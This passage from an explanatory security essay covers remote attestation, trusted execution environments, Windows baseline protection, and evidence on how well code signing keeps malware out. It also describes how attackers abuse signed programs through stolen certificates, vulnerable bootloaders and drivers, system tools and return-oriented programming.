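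Direct anonymous attestation, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, removes the need to trust that authority. The TPM generates a secret number, f. An issuer, such as the TPM's manufacturer, confirms that the TPM is genuine and signs f without seeing it. The TPM then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each attestation, which shows the verifier that the TPM holds the issuer's signature on some secret number without revealing the number or the signature. The verifier can tell that the TPM is one of the issuer's, but neither the verifier nor the issuer can tell which one. A draft by Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2024), listed in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, adds this issuer to the roles in RFC 9334.

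Some services need to recognise a returning device, for example to keep out banned ones. The TPM can send the service a pseudonym, which it calculates by raising a base number to the power f and keeping the remainder after division by a prime. The base depends on the service's name. Suppose the prime is 23 and f is 6. If the bank's base is 2, its pseudonym for the laptop is 18, because 2 to the power 6 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. If the shop's base is 3, its pseudonym is 16. The bank sees 18 at every visit, but with numbers of realistic size it has no practical way to link it to the shop's 16. If someone extracts f from a TPM and publishes it, every service can calculate that TPM's pseudonym and reject it.

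The scheme hides only the key. A customer who logs in to a bank has already given their name, and an unusual combination of firmware and kernel could identify one machine among thousands. Birkholz and colleagues also warned that evidence showing weak firmware would help an attacker choose targets.

Server hardware often provides less privacy. An AMD attestation report normally identifies the individual chip, although AMD offers cloud providers an alternative signing key whose certificates omit the chip's identity. Intel used a scheme related to direct anonymous attestation in early versions of SGX, its first widely used TEE, and later switched to ordinary signatures.

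### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot describes a whole machine, which is a problem when the machine belongs to someone else. A customer renting a cloud server would have to judge the provider's firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines). Even if all three were sound, the provider's administrators could still read the customer's data in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates the customer's part of the machine from the rest and measures only that part.

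| Technology | What it isolates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | An enclave, a protected region inside one application | The code and data loaded as the enclave is built; the report also identifies the enclave's signer |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The machine's initial contents, usually its firmware; later software can extend four further registers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The machine's initial memory and processor state |
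| NVIDIA confidential computing | Work on a GPU, and the traffic between it and the protected virtual machine | The GPU's firmware and configuration |

NVIDIA's measurement does not cover the programs the GPU runs. To learn about those, a relying party needs the measurement of the virtual machine that sends them, so it checks an Intel or AMD report together with NVIDIA's.

According to Asad and colleagues, AMD designed SEV-SNP to isolate virtual machines on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile. A small security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine without giving the hypervisor access to it. The memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it on the way back, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data in memory.

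Encryption alone would not be enough, because the hypervisor controls where each page of memory is physically stored. It could replace a page it cannot read with an older encrypted copy, perhaps one from before a password change. The chip therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and where that page belongs, and checks the table on every relevant access. If the hypervisor moves or swaps a page, the virtual machine gets an error instead of the wrong data.

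The security processor measures the virtual machine much as a TPM measures a boot. For every page it loads, it hashes together the digest so far, the hash of the page, and the page's address, type and permissions. Loading the same pages in a different order therefore gives a different digest. In a typical setup, the final digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, startup files, kernel options and initial processor state. It does not cover files the machine later reads from a disk or downloads. A customer can extend the protection to the disk by including a single hash of the whole file system in the measured items. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it.

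The chip derives its signing key from secrets fixed in the silicon and from the version of its security firmware. After a firmware update, the chip can sign with a new key, and a verifier can refuse reports signed with keys from versions that have known flaws.

A verifier normally discovers that somebody has modified a virtual machine only after the machine has started. AMD lets the customer supply a signed statement of the expected hash in advance, and the security processor, which also produces the attestation report, cancels the launch if the hash doesn't match. If the machine launches, the report identifies the key that signed the statement. A verifier can then accept any machine authorised by that key without tracking the hash of every version, just as it can with a list of signers for ordinary programs.

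The customer still has to trust AMD's chips, firmware and key management, and to trust the provider not to tamper physically with a running server. Researchers have broken TEEs both by exploiting flaws in such components and by physical tampering. SEV-SNP also can't stop the provider from switching off the virtual machine.

### What the isolation costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same AI workloads with protection on and off, on a server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The protected runs used TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which develops attestation software and so has an interest in low overhead figures, but they also published unfavourable results.

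| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, software tuned for protection | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software and settings | About 35–39% |

Protection barely slowed the GPU's own calculations. The delays came from communication, because the system encrypts every instruction sent to the GPU and all traffic between GPUs. Sending the GPU one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it.

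Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sent about 181 pieces of work for each step of a language model's output. Turning protection on raised the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, and the extra 12 microseconds or so per piece accounts for more than half of that increase. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single unit, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. The same hardware can therefore lose either 1% of its speed or more than a third, depending on the software.

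Encryption overhead is harder to reduce in training, because the GPUs must exchange large amounts of data throughout and the overhead grows with the amount. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or startup took, and their results come from one server.

Virtual machines under SEV-SNP or TDX usually run a few percent slower on work that stays inside the processor. They slow down more when they use disks and networks heavily, because data has to pass through unprotected memory on its way in and out. The first versions of SGX had only about 90 megabytes of usable protected memory, and programs that needed more slowed down sharply. Intel has since raised the limit on servers and dropped SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors.

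### Windows baseline protection

For an ordinary app developer, the hard part of attestation is interpreting the report. PCs differ in their firmware, graphics cards and drivers, so a developer who received raw measurements would need an enormous and constantly changing list of acceptable hashes. Windows baseline protection, the status that Microsoft put into preview in November 2026, reduces these measurements to a single true-or-false value.

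A PC reports true only if all eight protections in the baseline, such as Secure Boot and memory integrity, are in force. Windows determines this at startup, using measurements from the security processor. Turning off any of the eight requires a restart, so an app can check once and rely on the result until the PC next starts.

Apps can obtain the result in three forms. The simplest is the true-or-false answer. The second is a list of the missing protections, which lets the app tell the user what to fix. Both are local, so someone who controls the PC could alter the app to ignore them. The third, for more demanding uses, is a hardware-backed signed token. According to TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026), the developer checks this token on its own servers, which therefore act as both verifier and relying party.

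Schoolyear, which makes software for school exams, is testing the feature and checks a student's PC before an exam starts. Adobe, 1Password and the game platform Battle.net are also testing it. Developers decide what happens when a PC fails the check. TechSpot reported on 18 November that none of these companies had announced plans to lock anyone out.

The single true-or-false answer can mislead in both directions. A PC reports false if someone has turned off Secure Boot to run Linux alongside Windows, or memory integrity to speed up games, even if it has no malware on it. It can also report true while running malware, because the first version requires signed drivers but not signed applications. A student could pass Schoolyear's check and then open an unsigned cheating program without changing the answer, so the exam software would have to catch the program by other means.

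Microsoft plans to add requirements in later versions, so a PC that passes now may fail in future. It numbers the versions so developers know which standard a PC has met. A later version could require signed applications, but Microsoft did not announce such a requirement in November.

### What an attestation leaves open

An attested program may contain a flaw, just as a signed one may. Suppose a server starts with the expected kernel, and an attacker later exploits a bug in it over the network. The attacker now controls the machine, but the registers haven't changed because no new startup software has loaded. If a relying party then sends a new nonce, it still receives a correctly signed quote with all the expected values. The nonce proves that the signature is new, but the signed measurements date from startup, which may have been weeks ago.

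Some systems keep measuring after startup. Linux can hash each program before running it and extend a TPM register with the result. The tool Keylime repeatedly requests new quotes from a machine to look for unexpected entries. Together they can catch an intruder who installs a new program, but they can miss code the intruder injects into a program already running, as well as commands typed into an approved tool. The verifier also needs an expected hash for every program on the machine, including each update.

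Another approach is to attest less code, since a smaller program has fewer places for a flaw. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, applied this to relay services that pass requests from AI agents to the companies that run the models. An ordinary relay can read and alter everything that goes through it. They put only the part that handles the messages inside a TEE, with 851 lines of code on the trusted path, and had the user's computer check the measurement before sending anything. The protected relay added about six milliseconds to each request.

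If the publisher supplies the expected hash, a match shows only that the machine is running the publisher's program. Asad and colleagues pointed out that a virtual machine with a backdoor in it still gets a valid measurement. To connect the hash to source code, someone independent has to compile that source and get exactly the same bytes, and a different compiler version or a date stored in the file is enough to prevent this. Outsiders can't attempt this check on a closed-source program because they don't have the source.

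Somebody also has to read the source. Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the relay's security rules in its code and asked two commercially available AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. This is encouraging, but the relay has only 851 lines of code, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions. A program can also be compromised even when its source is clean and its hash matches. Anyone who rebuilt the login program with Ken Thompson's doctored compiler would have got the expected hash, but the program would also have accepted a secret password.

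## How well does signing keep harmful programs out?

The available evidence comes from comparisons between app stores, platforms and organisations, which differ in much more than their signature rules. A clean test would compare the number of infections on two equal groups of identical phones or PCs, one allowed to run any program and the other only signed ones.

### Google's malware ratio

In August 2025 Google announced that Android developers would have to verify their identity, even for apps that users sideload, meaning install from outside the official store, Google Play. In support of the change, Frey (2025) wrote in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that Google had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. In March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times.

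Google does not explain in either post whether it counted apps, installations or infected phones. The later post also refers to "sideloaded sources" in general, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. The increase therefore does not prove that sideloading became more dangerous.

Even a well-documented ratio would not tell users their own risk. In each of these invented examples, a company could truthfully report 50 times more malware from sideloading:

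| Invented example | Malicious apps in the store | Malicious apps among those sideloaded | Chance that at least one of four sideloaded apps is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware is rare | 1 in 100,000 | 50 in 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Malware is common | 1 in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | 19% |
| The company compares totals, not rates | 100 in 1 million | 5,000 in 50 million | 0.04% |

In the third example, sideloaded apps are no more dangerous than the store's. There are just more of them.

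According to Google's *Android Security 2018 Report*, harmful apps affected 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play. The rate was eight times higher, about 0.64%, on devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. Lookout (2026), a company that sells phone security, found malware in 3% of the apps it analysed from outside Google Play and 0.03% of those from the store. People don't choose apps at random from Lookout's collection, so 3% is not the risk of a typical installation.

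Google is also finding more malicious apps outside its store. It identified more than 27 million new ones in 2025, compared with 13 million in 2024 and 5 million in 2023, according to the German news site heise online. Some of the increase comes from more scanning, because Google introduced the real-time scanning behind these counts only in late 2023.

### Where unwanted Android apps come from

The most detailed independent measurement comes from an older study, *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), which used records from 12 million Android devices running a large security company's antivirus software. The study classed an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, so the category included aggressive advertising software as well as malware. Between June and September 2019, 18% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app.

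| How the app arrived | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of distinct app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Package installers, mostly files opened by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software from phone makers and carriers, usually pre-installed | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

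Google Play had one of the lowest rates of unwanted apps but still accounted for two-thirds of unwanted installs, because people used it far more than any other source. The ratios in the table also depend heavily on what is counted. Apps that came through package installers were four times as likely to be unwanted as those from Google Play when each distinct file is counted once, and about 19 times as likely when every install is counted.

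The share of unwanted apps was 0.7% in Amazon's store and 11.7% in Huawei's. Every Android app must be signed, so signing can't explain the difference. How carefully each store reviews apps is a more likely cause. About 1.8 million devices had apps signed with a test key whose private half is published with Android's source code, so anyone could have made those signatures.

A single figure for sideloading also combines different kinds of users. Someone who looks for pirated games takes risks that a user of an open-source app store does not. *ModZoo* (2024) examined "modded" apps, which third parties have altered, often to unlock paid features or add cheats to games. Antivirus engines were ten times more likely to mark these as malicious than the official versions.

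Google has better evidence on financial fraud. In its review of 2024, Google reported that over 95% of installations from major malware families associated with it came from browsers, messaging apps and file managers. This is compatible with the 2019 data, in which Kotzias and colleagues identified banking malware on only about 30,000 of the 12 million devices. Restricting sideloading could therefore prevent much fraud while barely reducing the total number of unwanted apps. Android Authority (2026) objected that Google's new rules do nothing about the malware that millions of people get from Google Play.

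### iPhones compared with Android phones

An iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed or authorised, so its infection rate is closer to a test of strict signing. In Nokia's 2020 report on malware in mobile networks, Android devices made up about 27% of all infected devices and iPhones under 2%. There were roughly three times as many Android phones as iPhones worldwide, which suggests an Android phone was about five times as likely to carry malware.

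Signing is only one possible reason why Nokia found less malware on iPhones than on Android phones. Apple also reviews apps before they reach its store and delivers security updates to most of its phones quickly, while many Android phones receive updates late or not at all. Both systems use a sandbox to limit the files and functions each app can reach, but the limits differ. Nokia could also detect only malware whose network traffic it recognised. It would probably have missed the expensive spyware that some governments use against iPhones, which gets in through software flaws and doesn't need a signed app.

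### Allowlists in organisations

The best-known evidence on allowlisting comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cybersecurity. It judged that allowlisting, updating applications, updating operating systems and restricting administrator accounts would together have stopped at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2011. The figure covers all four measures, so it doesn't show how much allowlisting would have achieved alone.

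ICS-CERT, an American government team, handled attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power stations and water plants. In 2015 it assessed seven security measures separately and estimated that allowlisting could have stopped 38% of its incidents from the previous two years, more than any other measure. These computers run the same few programs for years, so allowlists suit them unusually well.

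Both figures are expert judgements made after the event, on the assumption that an attacker blocked by an allowlist would have given up. Some would instead have misused programs already on the list. The agencies also saw only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

Organisations also find allowlists hard to maintain, as Morar and Chess suspected in 2000. Australia has since expanded its four measures to eight. In 2024 only 15% of its government bodies met the required standard on all eight. The figure had been 25% a year earlier, and it fell partly because the agency had made the standard stricter.

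### How malware gets a valid signature

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) was the first published systematic study of signed Windows malware. It used antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers, covering about 70 million distinct files. Only about one in 67 flagged files carried any signature.

A signed-only policy would therefore have blocked nearly all of these files. But Windows ran unsigned programs, so most malware authors had little reason to obtain a signature. More of them would try to get one if Windows ran only signed programs.

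Kim and colleagues then removed adware and similar software, and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus engines flagged. This left 325 samples of signed malware, of which 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. If a certificate had signed both malware and harmless programs, they inferred that attackers had stolen the key or infected the publisher's computers. If it had signed only malware, they checked company registers to see whether the named publisher existed.

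| How the attackers obtained the signature | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stole a legitimate publisher's key | 72 |
| Impersonated a real company to a certificate authority | 22 |
| Applied through a shell company | 5 |
| Infected a developer's computer, so that the developer signed the malware | 3 |
| Unclear | 9 |

They wrote to 23 of the publishers whose keys appeared to have been stolen. Eight replied, and five of those had not known about the abuse.

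*Certified Malware* also showed that a signature can weaken other defences. Kim and colleagues copied signatures from legitimate programs onto five ransomware samples. The copied signatures didn't match the files, yet 34 antivirus products that had detected the originals missed at least one altered version. Antivirus software often skips signed files to save time, and these products had not checked the signatures properly.

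A much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), collected 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files, the latest from 2024. About 1.3 million were malware and the rest were merely unwanted. Only 17% of the malware had a matching signature from a recognised certificate authority. Most of the rest had copied or malformed signatures, which Windows treats as coming from an unknown publisher.

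The 17% still amounts to 228,206 files, signed with 11,797 certificates. Zhao and colleagues could establish how the attackers had obtained a certificate in fewer than 5% of cases, but those cases show how each method works:

- **Stolen keys:** After a theft, 78% of the certificates went on signing the owner's genuine programs, so the owners had probably noticed nothing. The malware went undetected for an average of 66 days after signing. Keeping keys in secure hardware, as certificate authorities now require, doesn't stop an attacker from using them through an infected computer.
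- **Fraudulent purchases:** One large authority charged $539 for a one-year certificate. Of the certificates that attackers obtained by fraud, 84% were for one year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software. After the authority Sectigo revoked two of one group's certificates, the group obtained 16 more from it under false identities. Other applicants evaded checks by changing a company's name slightly, for example by replacing a capital I with a small l.

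Attackers can also pay someone else to get their malware signed. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) studied four leading black-market sellers of Windows certificates and found that by 2017 buying from such sellers had become more common than stealing keys or applying for certificates directly. Slides on the research in OWASP's *Black Market of Code signings certs* suggest that the sellers obtained certificates from certificate authorities by using shell companies or impersonating other companies. A seller can either hand over the certificate or keep it and sign each customer's malware for a fee.

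This trade is evidence that signatures block some malware, since criminals wouldn't pay for one if unsigned files worked just as well. But a few hundred dollars can be enough to get past the check. That price may deter a small-time scammer, but not a ransomware gang expecting millions.

In October 2025, Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates that a single group, which it calls Vanilla Tempest, had used mainly to sign fake installers for the meeting program Teams. The installers opened a backdoor that the group used to deploy ransomware. Some of the signatures came from Microsoft's own signing service, whose certificates last only three days. This limits how much malware an attacker can sign with each certificate, but expiry doesn't invalidate timestamped files.

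### How often revocation fails

When *Certified Malware* was published, certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 abused certificates it examined. Kim and colleagues estimated that about 80% of abused certificates were still unrevoked more than five years after they were first used to sign malware. Authorities had revoked four of the five certificates issued to shell companies but only about 15% of the stolen ones, perhaps to avoid disabling the real publishers' programs.

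In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) examined revocation using seven datasets and found failures at each of three stages. Abused certificates took a long time to discover and revoke, authorities sometimes set the revocation date too late to cover the malware, and some computers never received the revocation.

These problems persist. Authorities had revoked 2,072 (17.6%) of the 11,797 certificates that signed malware in the 2026 study. Zhao and colleagues also examined 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped files, and 322 certificates had a revocation date that left some malicious files valid. At the end of the study, 91,346 malware samples still passed Microsoft's signature-checking tool.

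Zhao and colleagues also found a reason certificates go unrevoked that earlier studies had missed. Windows expects the notice revoking a certificate to be signed with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued it. Once the intermediate has expired, the certificate authority may no longer be able to sign the notice, and some industry standards require it to destroy the old key. The malware's timestamp still keeps its signature valid. The researchers call certificates that meet these conditions "ghost certificates", and counted 3,789 among the 9,725 unrevoked ones.

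Windows blocked one espionage program signed with a ghost certificate, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passed.

### Malicious code signed at source

An attacker who gets malicious code into a program before its publisher signs it doesn't need to steal or buy a signing certificate. In *Certified Malware*, Kim and colleagues describe an early example, Induc, which infected the tools developers used to compile Delphi programs. Every program built with the infected tools contained a copy of Induc, and some publishers signed these programs. The researchers found Induc on 93,016 computers, only 180 of which had the Delphi compiler.

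In 2015, an attack much like Ken Thompson's doctored compiler reached the iPhone, the platform with the strictest signing rules. Developers, mostly in China, downloaded an unofficial copy of Apple's programming tool Xcode that added malicious code to whatever they compiled. They signed the resulting apps in good faith, and Apple's review approved them. Emails disclosed in a later court case showed that about 128 million people had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* recounts that in 2017 attackers also got malicious code into a signed release of CCleaner, a popular clean-up program for Windows.

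The best-known case involves SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors corporate and government networks. Attackers, whom the American government later identified as Russian intelligence, broke into the system that built Orion. They installed a program that waited for a build to begin, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the resulting update as usual.

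In 2020, about 18,000 customers installed infected updates signed by SolarWinds, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. An allowlist would not have helped a customer who had approved SolarWinds as a signer or approved the update by its hash. Revocation was useful only after the security company FireEye discovered the attack in December, months after the first infected update.

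### What Android's rollout could show

Google is introducing identity checks for Android developers in stages, which could provide a better test than any of the comparisons above. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Other countries follow from January 2027.

If Google published malware rates by country, researchers could compare the change in the first four countries to get the new rules with the change in similar countries without them. Suppose that, over the same months, the number of phones with a harmful app falls from 400 to 300 per 100,000 in Thailand, which has the rules, and from 380 to 340 in Malaysia, which doesn't. The best estimate of the rules' effect is the difference between the two falls, 100 minus 40, or 60 phones per 100,000. This method,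 called difference-in-differences, assumes that both rates would have fallen by the same amount without the rules.

That assumption is doubtful here, because Google chose the four countries for their particular problem with fraudulent apps, and unusually high rates often fall on their own. Some also received other protections early. In 2024, for example, Google began blocking certain risky sideloaded apps in Singapore before it did so in most other places.

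The first stage also doesn't yet cover the most important source of malware, apps that people download from websites or receive in messages. These are the main route for financial fraud, according to Google's own figures. Google originally planned to cover every app in the four countries but later limited this stage to installations from seven stores, including its own and those of Samsung and Xiaomi. If malware rates barely change by January, that would be weak evidence about how well the full rules work.

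Google will extend the checks to all countries and all installation sources over several months, according to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). This next stage could be more informative if countries receive the full rules on different dates, because researchers could compare those that have the rules with those still waiting. They would need monthly malware rates for each country and installation source, all based on the same definition of malware. They would also need figures on money lost to fraud, because scammers who can no longer get an app installed may talk their victims into making a transfer instead.

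The results would also show whether checking developers' identities is enough without reviewing their apps. Frey compared the new requirement to an identity check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs, so most users should notice little difference. If criminals can buy verified Android identities as easily as they buy Windows certificates, malware rates might fall at first and then rise again, and a comparison lasting only a few months would miss the later rise.

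## What can attackers do with properly signed programs?

Attackers can use stolen keys, shell companies or tampered builds to get a valid signature on a program that should not have one. They can avoid needing a new signature by misusing a legitimate program that an honest publisher has already signed. Some signed programs contain flaws that let other code in, and some are general-purpose tools that carry out whatever instructions they receive. An attacker can also take over a signed program while it is running.

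### Eleven forgotten bootloaders

In February 2026 the Slovak security company ESET reported eleven old copies of shim, the small Microsoft-signed program that lets Linux start under Secure Boot. According to ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026; UEFI is the standard for modern PC firmware), any of them would let an attacker run unsigned code at startup on most PCs. The attacker could bring a copy of the old shim, so the attack would work even on a PC without Linux, as long as it trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' software.

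Several of the shims came from Linux distributions, including Red Hat, Oracle and openSUSE. Others came from a disk-wiping program, a PC diagnostics tool and the exam system of Finland's Matriculation Examination Board.

Each shim accepts any bootloader signed with its distributor's key, and for the larger distributions that meant close to a hundred files. Many were years old and had well-known flaws. ESET's demonstration needed no forged signatures because it paired Oracle's signed shim with a signed bootloader from an old Oracle Linux installation disc, which still included a command for loading unsigned code.

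The old shims also lacked later protections. Shim began checking generation numbers in version 15.3. The eleven shims were version 0.9 or older, so they would load bootloaders that newer shims rejected.

*Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass*, a notice from CERT/CC, the American centre that coordinated the response, explains that many companies had made their own versions of shim and did not update them when the main project fixed its flaws. Nobody then revoked the old copies. *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (Schneier, 2026) includes an account that blames Microsoft for this. That seems fair, since Microsoft had signed the shims and could change the forbidden list on nearly every PC. The old copies remained trusted even after the 2011 certificate expired in June.

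Microsoft added the hashes of all eleven to the forbidden list on 9 June, almost four months after ESET's report. The entries take up only about half a kilobyte of the roughly 32 available. CERT/CC still advised administrators to test the change first and to update their bootloaders before updating the list, because a PC that gets the updates in the wrong order may not start.

Neither ESET nor CERT/CC described an attack that had used these shims. An attacker would already need administrator rights or some other way to change the startup files. The shims would then let the attacker load malware before the operating system and its security software, and such malware can sometimes survive a reinstallation of the system. Criminals do want this ability, and in 2022 sellers offered a kit called BlackLotus for about $5,000. It got past Secure Boot with an old Windows bootloader that Microsoft had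 fixed but not yet revoked.

ESET could not say how many other old shims PCs still accept. Since 2017 volunteers have reviewed each new shim in public before Microsoft signs it, but there is no complete public record of the earlier ones.

### Flawed drivers

Attackers use signed Windows drivers in much the same way, and far more often. The malware carries a copy of a genuine driver with a known flaw, installs it and exploits the flaw to act with the kernel's powers. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver". Updating the driver on the victim's PC doesn't help, because the attacker supplies the old version.

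Installing a driver requires administrator rights, but an attacker who already has them can still gain more control by installing a flawed driver. Monzani, Parata and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling BYOVD Threats*, explain that Windows protects some programs even from administrators, including its own antivirus software. Only the kernel can shut these programs down. A flawed driver can let malware shut them down or load a second driver that has no signature.

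Some of these drivers are dangerous because of what their makers designed them to do. The game company Capcom shipped one to catch cheats. It let any program, including malware, run code of its choice with the kernel's powers, switching off a processor protection before the code ran and switching it back on afterwards.

Ransomware gangs often use flawed but properly signed drivers to disable security software just before they encrypt a victim's files. ESET's *EDR killers explained* draws on almost 90 tools made to disable endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors a company's computers. Flawed drivers were the most common method. Other tools misused legitimate programs for removing deeply hidden malware, or cut off the EDR software's communications without using a driver.

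Windows has a blocklist of known vulnerable drivers, but Microsoft can't list a driver until somebody finds its flaw. Monzani and colleagues built a system that runs malware in a virtual machine and records what its drivers do in the kernel. They tested 8,779 samples, which loaded 773 different signed drivers. The system flagged 48 drivers for suspicious behaviour, and the researchers confirmed by hand that seven had previously unreported flaws.

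A blocklist also has to reach the PC to work. In 2022 the security analyst Will Dormann found that many Windows 10 machines had not received blocklist updates for almost three years.

### Tools that run unsigned instructions

An interpreter, such as Python or PowerShell (which administrators use to manage Windows), is a program that reads instructions from a text file, called a script, and carries them out. When a user runs a Python script, the operating system checks the interpreter's signature but treats the script as a file for the interpreter to open, like a photo in an editor. Unless the interpreter checks scripts itself, it will run one that deletes every document on the machine.

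Attackers can also misuse the signed tools that come with Windows, including ones that download files, schedule tasks, change security settings and copy a program's memory for debugging, along with any passwords in it. In 2024 the security company Kaspersky described ShrinkLocker, a malicious script that locked victims out of their files with BitLocker, the Microsoft-signed disk encryption program built into Windows.

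Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues examined 31.8 million samples of Windows malware in *Survivalism* (2021), the largest published measurement. On average, 9.4% of the samples in their datasets used programs already on the system for malicious purposes. Among samples linked to skilled, persistent groups, many of them working for governments, the rate was 26.3%.

In 2025 the security company Bitdefender reported a much higher figure. It found that attackers used such tools in 84% of the most serious incidents it analysed. The figure is higher partly because Bitdefender counted whole attacks. An intruder who spends a week inside a network will probably use a system tool at some point, even if most of the malicious files in the attack never do.

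Neither figure measures how many attacks would get past a signed-only policy. Most of the samples that *Survivalism* counted as using system tools were malicious programs that called a tool after they had started, and a signed-only PC would have blocked any that were unsigned. To get round the policy, an attacker needs to reach an interpreter without first running their own program, for example by persuading someone to paste a command into PowerShell.

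The policy can be extended to scripts if the interpreter checks them against it. On a PC with Microsoft's application control switched on, PowerShell checks each script with Windows and runs unapproved ones in a restricted mode that cannot reach most of the system. Linux added a similar feature in 2025 that lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether a file may execute. The policy doesn't restrict scripts run by an interpreter that skips this check, as Python on Windows normally does.

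Microsoft also publishes a list of programs that it recommends organisations block because attackers can use them to get round application control. Many are Microsoft's own, including debuggers and tools for building software. Blocking them would make little difference to a cashier, but it would stop the work of programmers and of anyone who relies on AI agents, which do much of their work by issuing commands to these tools.

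Even on the iPhone, Apple lets some unsigned code run. To run web pages quickly, Safari's JavaScript engine turns their scripts into machine code on the spot, so Apple cannot sign that code in advance. Apple allows very few programs to do this and isolates them from the rest of the phone.

### Building an attack from signed code

An attacker can also exploit a bug in how a signed program handles memory. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 100-character message but doesn't check the message's length. A longer message overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This may include a return address, which tells the processor where to continue after finishing the current piece of code.

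In early attacks, the message contained new machine code, and the overwritten address pointed to it. Processors and operating systems then began marking memory as either writable or executable, but not both, so the attacker's message could no longer run as code. On an iPhone, the page-by-page hash checks would also reject it.

Hovav Shacham showed in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007) that an attacker doesn't need to supply any code. A large program already contains thousands of snippets that end in a "return" instruction. The attacker overwrites memory with a list of the snippets' addresses, and each return sends the processor to the next address on the list. Shacham called this return-oriented programming.

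Suppose that a program stores a user's access level at location 500, and that level 7 gives full control. The attacker finds three snippets in the program and arranges memory like this:

| What the attacker writes | What the processor does |
|---|---|
| Address of snippet A, then the number 7 | Loads 7 into register 1 and returns |
| Address of snippet B, then the number 500 | Loads 500 into register 2 and returns |
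| Address of snippet C | Stores register 1 at the location in register 2 |

The attacker now has full control, and every instruction that ran came from the signed program. Because the attacker changed only data, the page hashes still match and the machine's attestation would be unchanged.

Shacham found enough snippets in one standard Linux library to carry out any computation. Some contained instructions that no programmer had written. Instructions on Intel-type processors vary in length, so a processor that starts reading one byte late can find different instructions. In one of Shacham's examples, ten bytes hold two instructions that test a value and record the outcome. If the processor starts at the second byte instead, it stores a number in memory, swaps two registers, adds one and returns. A year later, Shacham and colleagues showed that the technique also works on processors with fixed-length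 instructions, so these accidental instructions are useful but not necessary.

Several protections have made such attacks much harder since 2007:

- **Random addresses:** The operating system loads programs and libraries at unpredictable locations, so the attacker doesn't know what to put in the list. Some systems already did this in 2007, but 32-bit machines had few locations to choose from. In an experiment from 2004, Shacham and others guessed the right one in under four minutes on average. Current 64-bit systems have far more, and attackers usually look for a second bug that reveals an address.
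- **Shadow stacks:** Intel and AMD processors sold since 2020 can keep a protected second copy of each return address. If the two copies differ, the program stops.
- **Pointer authentication:** Since 2018, iPhones have attached a short cryptographic code to return addresses, and an attacker has to forge this code to change one.
- **Memory tagging:** The iPhones that Apple released in September 2025 label each block of memory and stop a program that reaches a block with the wrong label. This catches many of the bugs themselves, before an attacker can redirect anything.

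None of these defences stops every attack. In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu and colleagues made some real programs carry out computations of their choice by changing only the values the programs worked on, without altering any return addresses. A shadow stack doesn't detect this, because the program only takes paths its programmers intended.

Programming languages such as Rust prevent most memory bugs. Google has written much of Android's new code in such languages, and memory bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Preventing these bugs probably does more against return-oriented programming than any change to signing rules could.

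### Jekyll on iOS

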